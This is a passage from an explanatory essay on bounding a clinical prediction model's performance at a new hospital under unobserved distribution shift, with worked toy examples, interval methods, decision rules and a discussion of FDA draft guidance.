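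The employment result shows that one missing variable can cause most of a drop in performance, but not how often this happens between hospitals. A hospital network with several sites could apply the decomposition to each pair of sites and use the largest middle term as an allowance for changes in outcome rates.

### Whether visible differences predict hidden ones

Even when there are no earlier hospitals to compare it with, the target hospital has its own covariate records. If hospitals with similar patients also tend to have similar outcome rates given the covariates, the observed shift in covariates could set a limit on the unobserved shift in those outcome rates. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested this idea on two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

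For each hypothesis, they tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another. The only data they used from the site being predicted were covariates such as age, gender and education. Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained the actual result too rarely. Adjusting for covariates did not fix this, and sometimes made the intervals miss more often, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

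They then measured both shifts on a standard scale. Written for a model's loss instead of an experimental effect, the two measures are

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(\bar x_{j,\text{target}}-\bar x_{j,\text{source}})^2}{\operatorname{var}_{\text{source}}(x_j)}},\qquad t_{L|X}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L-\mu(X)]\big|}{\operatorname{sd}_{\text{source}}(L-\mu(X))}.$$

The covariate shift *t*<sub>X</sub> is a kind of average, across the *J* covariates, of the difference between the source and target means in standard deviations. The hidden shift *t*<sub>L|X</sub> is the difference between the target's average loss and the average predicted from its patients' covariates using μ(*X*), the expected loss at the source given covariates *X*. Jin and colleagues found that the hidden shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift, and tended to be larger when the covariate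 shift was larger.

This suggests a simple interval, the covariate-adjusted estimate plus or minus *t*<sub>X</sub> times the standard deviation of *L* − μ(*X*). In the replication data, these intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals from a KL ball also had enough coverage but were much wider, even though the researchers had used data to choose the radius.

The finding is compatible with the employment example, where the hidden shift accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, because Cai and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy, while Jin and colleagues divided each shift by the relevant standard deviation. In the toy example, the standard deviation is 0.187 for individual losses within risk groups and 0.080 for conditional losses between groups. If the two shifts were equally large on the standardized scale, the hidden one would therefore change the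 Brier score 2.3 times as much.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shift, in which many small, unrelated influences make some kinds of participant slightly more common and others slightly less. These influences are no more likely to affect hidden variables than recorded ones, so the size of one shift gives information about the size of the other. The hidden shift tends to be smaller because random assignment to treatment stays the same at every site. The model is a sensible description of replications that try to copy an original study, but they warn against applying it where recruitment changes deliberately, for example from university students to middle-aged people.

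Hospitals choose treatments, coding rules and laboratory equipment as a matter of policy, so the differences between them are often neither small nor random. When Dutta and colleagues changed only the definition of sepsis, the AUROC changed but the covariates did not. The covariate shift was zero apart from sampling error, so the interval would have had no width. The interval would also have no width for the toy target where only one outcome rate differs. It would contain only 0.147, while the target's Brier score is 0.187.

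Sampling error may also explain part of the pattern. Both measures include more of it when the sites are small, so they would rise and fall together to some extent even if the populations were identical. This effect would largely disappear between hospitals with 100,000 patients each. Until someone repeats the analysis with prediction models and patient records, a large covariate shift is a good reason to allow for a large hidden shift, but a large hidden shift shouldn't be ruled out just because the covariate shift is small.

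### Whether the next hospital resembles the past ones

These ways of setting a limit all assume that past differences are a guide to future ones. There is reason to doubt this here, because hospitals with published validations must have had outcome data, and often research staff and good follow-up as well. The target hospital has no outcome data, and whatever prevents it from collecting it could be associated with differences in care. Published sites may also belong to the same networks and use the same record systems, so even a large pool of them may be unlike the target hospital.

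Defenders of empirical limits can reply that an analyst who ignores past hospitals still has to pick a number, and has less reason for it. Analysts can also use covariate records to partly check whether the target hospital resembles past ones. If a classifier can easily distinguish the target's patients from those at every earlier hospital, the analyst has little reason to treat the target as another draw from the same pool. If it can't, the patients are similar in their recorded covariates, but their outcomes may still differ.

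Clinicians can also list known differences that were not present among the earlier hospitals, such as a new treatment or a different definition of the outcome, and the analyst can add these to the shift set separately. If the definition of sepsis differs, for instance, relabelling the source data under the target's definition will give a better answer than raising a general limit by an arbitrary amount. This helps only with differences that someone has noticed.

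Past variation between hospitals is a reasonable minimum for the shift to allow. If hospitals have already differed by some amount, allowing only smaller shifts is hard to defend unless the target hospital's own records rule out the larger ones. Past variation can't also set a maximum, because a new hospital may differ from all the earlier ones in a way that none of them recorded.

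## How to report a range and decide with it

Once an analyst has chosen how large a shift to allow, the range of possible performance depends on the source's outcome rates. The analyst estimates these rates from a limited number of patients, so both ends of the range are also estimates. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis*, call the range itself an ignorance region, and the wider range that also allows for sampling error an uncertainty region.

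Suppose the toy evaluation used 1,000 source patients, 250 in each risk group, and each group's odds of the outcome can halve or double at the target hospital. The estimated Brier score then ranges from 0.112 (standard error 0.0035) to 0.198 (standard error 0.0092). The upper end is less certain mainly because doubling the odds of a small risk almost doubles any error in estimating it.

### Adding sampling error to the ends

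The usual method comes from Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. Write *L̂* and *Û* for the estimated ends and se<sub>L</sub> and se<sub>U</sub> for their standard errors. The 95% interval is

$$\big[\hat L-c\,\mathrm{se}_L,\;\;\hat U+c\,\mathrm{se}_U\big],\qquad \Phi\!\left(c+\frac{\hat U-\hat L}{\max(\mathrm{se}_L,\mathrm{se}_U)}\right)-\Phi(-c)=0.95,$$

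where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the range has no width, *c* is 1.96, as in an ordinary confidence interval. If the range is at least twice as wide as the larger standard error, *c* is about 1.64.

The multiplier falls because the true value can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If it is near the upper end, the interval can realistically miss it only by stopping too low, so the whole 5% chance of a miss can go to that side. The toy range is over nine times as wide as its larger standard error, so the smaller multiplier applies and gives an interval from 0.106 to 0.213.

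This interval has a 95% chance of containing the target's actual Brier score. A wider interval, 0.105 to 0.216, uses 1.96 at each end, which is enough to give it a 95% chance of containing the whole identification range. A hospital deciding for itself needs only the narrower interval, but a developer who publishes one range for many hospitals has reason to cover the whole identification range, because some of those hospitals may be near one end and some near the other.

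Many analysts calculate an ordinary 95% interval for each value of the sensitivity parameter and report the lowest and highest limits. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) shows that this is equivalent to extending the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end, so the resulting interval is valid but slightly wider than necessary for a single hospital.

The multiplier 1.64 is too small when the range is very narrow, so it can't be used in every case, although that would be simpler. Under transportability, the interval in the toy example is 0.147 plus or minus 0.012. An analyst who allowed a tiny departure from transportability and switched to 1.64 would report plus or minus 0.010. The interval would be shorter even though the analyst had assumed less, and its true coverage would be only about 90%.

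Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof for the Imbens–Manski interval requires an unusually accurate estimate of the range's width when the range is narrow. In practice, the lower estimate must never be able to exceed the upper one. Most bounds for missing data meet this condition, and so does the toy range, because both its ends come from the same four outcome rates.

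The analyst must also fix the shift set before looking at the data. If the limit on the odds came from a few earlier hospitals, the interval doesn't account for the sampling error in that limit.

When the standard errors have no convenient formula, as with a worst-case AUROC, the analyst can try the bootstrap, which recalculates both ends of the range on many random resamples of the patients. *Inference about ATE from Observational Studies with Continuous Outcome and Unmeasured Confounding* (2013) uses the shortest interval that contains both recalculated ends in 95% of resamples and misses equally often on each side. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) extends the Imbens–Manski approach from single numbers to whole functions. A similar method might suit a curve of worst-case performance against shift size, though the paper is about treatment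 effects.

### When the ends are unreliable

If the subpopulation is a small share *a* of patients, there are few patients from whom to estimate the worst case. The variance formula of Subbaswamy and colleagues contains a factor of 1/*a*². Most of the variance comes from only a share *a* of patients, so the standard error usually grows roughly as 1/√*a*, but it can still be too large. In their sepsis study, the worst tenth of the evaluation sample would include only about 21 patients with sepsis. If the model caught 17 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 60% to 92%.

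Poor overlap has a similar effect. Suppose one kind of patient makes up 1% of the 1,000 source patients and 40% of patients at the target hospital. Ten people then receive 40% of the weight in the estimate. If the model's true error rate for such patients is 40%, chance variation among those ten alone gives the estimated overall error rate a standard error of 6 percentage points.

If some of the target's patients are unlike any at the source, a standard error cannot capture the uncertainty about them. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) handles the equivalent problem for treatment effects by assuming the worst about people outside the overlap and estimating the effect for everyone else. Suppose 5% of the toy target's patients are unlike any at the source, the model predicts a risk of 0.10 for all of them, and transportability holds for everyone else. Their average Brier loss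 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.81, so the model's Brier score at the hospital is between 0.140 and 0.180. If clinicians are confident that between 5% and 40% of these patients have the outcome, the score is between 0.142 and 0.156.

### A report for the toy model

A reader can't judge a range without knowing what the analyst allowed to change. In the example report below, the analyst had data from 19 earlier hospitals to help set the limit on those changes.

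| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Brier score (lower is better) |
| Source data | 1,000 patients with complete outcomes |
| What may differ at the target | Outcome rate in each risk group, separately |
| What stays the same | Mix of risk groups, checked against the target's records |
| Size of the shift | Odds of the outcome up to 2 times higher or lower |
| Reason for this size | No earlier hospital needed a limit above 1.8 |
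| Estimate if transportability holds | 0.147 (95% interval 0.135 to 0.158) |
| Identification range | 0.112 to 0.198 |
| 95% interval for the target's score | 0.106 to 0.213 |
| Tipping point for a score of 0.20 | 2.04 times, or 1.7 times after allowing for sampling error |
| Changes left out | A different definition of the outcome; later changes in care, including any that the model causes |

A report should give the tipping point both as estimated and after allowing for sampling error. The estimate of 2.04 is just outside the shift set, so the model seems to pass. Allowing for sampling error lowers it to 1.7, which is less than at least one earlier hospital may have needed.

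Comparing the model with current practice also helps, because few people know what Brier score to demand. The toy model beat a flat prediction of 26.25% by at least 0.004 everywhere in this shift set. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.089 in the model's favour to 0.007 against it, so 1,000 source patients are too few to show that the model is better. About 7,000 would be enough if the estimates stayed the same.

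### Acting on the range

If the highest acceptable Brier score is 0.22, every score in the range is acceptable. The hospital can use the model without knowing where in the range the model's score falls, provided the hospital is satisfied with the shift set and watches for changes the set leaves out.

If the highest acceptable score is 0.10, the whole interval is unacceptable and the hospital should reject the model. It should also question the standard, because the outcomes are too uncertain for any model that uses only these four risk groups to score as low as 0.10 at any hospital in the shift set. The hospital can therefore loosen the standard, find better covariates or use no model.

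A limit of 0.20 falls between the upper end of the range and the upper confidence limit. More source patients would lower the confidence limit, and 100,000 would bring it just below 0.20. If the limit is instead 0.18, it falls inside the identification range, so no number of source patients can settle the question. The hospital then has three main options, which it can combine.

The hospital can restrict which patients the model is used for. If it used the model only for the lower two risk groups, the worst-case Brier score would fall to 0.122, but mostly because these patients' outcomes are easier to predict, and doctors may need little help with them. Restricting what the model can do may be better, for example by letting it prompt an extra examination but never cancel one. If the model then missed a case, the patient would be about as well off as without it, unless doctors had come to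 rely on the model and looked less carefully.

A silent trial runs the model on current patients without showing its predictions to clinicians. Within days, the hospital would learn how many patients the model flags, which inputs are missing and whether predictions arrive in time to be useful. It could not measure accuracy until it recorded outcomes, but the model would not have influenced the treatment behind those outcomes.

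Of these options, only collecting local outcomes can replace the range with an estimate. It requires staff time and may take a year if the outcome is death within a year. When the range straddles the limit, I usually expect a silent trial with follow-up of a random sample to be worth the delay, unless these patients' current care is clearly poor.

### What 100 or 1,000 labelled patients would show

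If the model is wrong about exactly 10% of the hospital's patients, tracing the outcomes of a random sample of patients might rule out a higher error rate with 95% confidence. The last two columns give the chance of this.

| Patients with outcomes | Errors | 95% interval | Chance of ruling out 15% | Chance of ruling out 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 32% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | over 99% | over 99% |

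So 100 patients are often enough to exclude a terrible model but not a mediocre one.

Observing outcomes for even 100 local patients can narrow the range as much as a strong assumption does. If the toy model flags only the top risk group and each group's odds can at most halve or double, its error rate at the target hospital is between 12.6% and 32.8%. If the model made 21 errors in 100 local patients, the 95% interval would be 13.5% to 30.3%, which is slightly narrower and doesn't require assuming a limit on the odds.

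This works only if the hospital traces nearly everyone in the sample. Suppose it selects 1,000 patients, loses track of 200, and finds 80 errors among the other 800. Without assumptions about the missing patients, the error rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. A sample of 100 with complete follow-up would give a narrower interval, so a small sample with complete follow-up is usually better than a large one with many patients missing.

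When an outcome is rare, a simple random sample has too few cases for a useful estimate of sensitivity. If 2.1% of patients have sepsis, for example, 1,000 random patients include only about 21 cases. The hospital can instead check for sepsis in a large share of flagged patients and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection. It can't skip the unflagged patients, because they include all the cases the model missed.

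### Choosing by worst case or by expected performance

Suppose a second, more cautious model predicts risks of 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 for the four toy groups. The table compares it with the toy model when each group's odds can halve or double. The last column shows how much worse each model could be than the other at the same hospital.

| Model | Brier score at the source | Worst-case Brier score | Largest disadvantage |
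|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.147 | 0.198 | 0.011 |
| Cautious model | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.017 |

A hospital choosing by worst case would pick the cautious model. To choose by expected performance, it must also say how likely each possibility is. Suppose it assumes that it either resembles the source or is the toy model's worst case. The cautious model then has the lower expected score only if the worst case is more than 28% likely.

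One reason to use the worst case is that nobody has a good basis for such probabilities. Another is that a hospital can't offset its own bad result against good results elsewhere. The drawback is that the choice depends entirely on the most extreme hospital in the shift set, however unlikely it is. If the odds could change by a factor of only 1.2, the toy model would have the better worst case too, so the choice depends on a debatable limit.

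Expected performance makes more sense for a developer who supplies hundreds of hospitals and has results from many of them, although a good average can hide a few hospitals where the model does harm. Minimax regret is a compromise that selects the model whose largest shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. Here it selects the toy model, because the cautious model's largest shortfall against the toy model is bigger than its largest advantage over it.

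### Too wide to use, or too narrow to trust

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* quotes Robins and Greenland, who argued in 1996 that wide bounds are worth reporting because they show how far a decision depends on strong prior beliefs. A single estimate from the same data depends on those beliefs just as much, but does not show it. Robins and Greenland were replying to the common criticism that bounds are too wide to support a decision.

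Bounds can also be narrow enough to be useful. The same paper analyses a study of whether a whooping cough vaccine makes the disease less severe in people who would catch it whether or not they were vaccinated. A simple comparison of infected people gives a 31-percentage-point reduction in the risk of severe disease. With no limit on the sensitivity parameter, the estimated reduction is between 15 and 57 points, and the 95% interval, 4 to 70 points, excludes zero.

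The opposite criticism, that a narrow range creates false confidence, is harder to answer. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) shows that wrong assumptions can make an interval narrow. Suppose one source hospital's data imply that the target's Brier score is at least 0.17, and another's that it is at most 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.01. The assumptions appear to conflict, but extending each end by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval from 0.154 to 0.166. The standard test for conflict would not reject the assumptions, because it checks only whether the interval is empty.

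Stoye averages the two ends, weighted by their precision, extends 1.96 standard errors of that average on either side, and reports everything covered by this interval or the original one. In this example, the result is 0.146 to 0.174. This keeps the interval from becoming absurdly short, but if the assumptions are wrong, the value it is designed to cover may not be the one the hospital cares about.

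No formula can show whether a plausible assumption is false. In the toy model, assuming a uniform tilt gave a much narrower AUROC range than letting the odds change separately. An analyst can at least report both ranges and say which assumption accounts for the difference. A hospital should trust a narrow range only as much as it trusts the reasons for the assumptions that narrowed it.

### What regulators ask for

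The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and results broken down by patient characteristics, geographic site and equipment. It also recommends that test data generally come from sites that did not help develop the model, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Its recommendations on labelling and representative data do not include a worst-case analysis or a sensitivity analysis for shifts between hospitals.

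Results from three sites are a useful check but a weak guide to the worst case. Even if a new hospital came from the same pool as those three, the model would have a one in four chance of performing worse there than at any of them.

Some of the draft's other recommendations would also suit a range. It asks developers to describe all known limitations in the labelling, which could include the tipping point and the changes the range doesn't cover. Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose work the FDA helped fund, suggest including the worst subpopulation in a "warning label". According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft also recommends a statistical analysis plan that specifies subgroup analyses in advance. A developer could fix the shift set in the same plan so that no one can narrow it after seeing the results.

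The draft is not binding, and Blue Goat Cyber, a cybersecurity vendor, still described it as a draft in October 2026. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the FDA has also requested public comment on how to measure and manage these devices' performance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, but the OECD says it neither vets nor endorses the tools in the catalogue.
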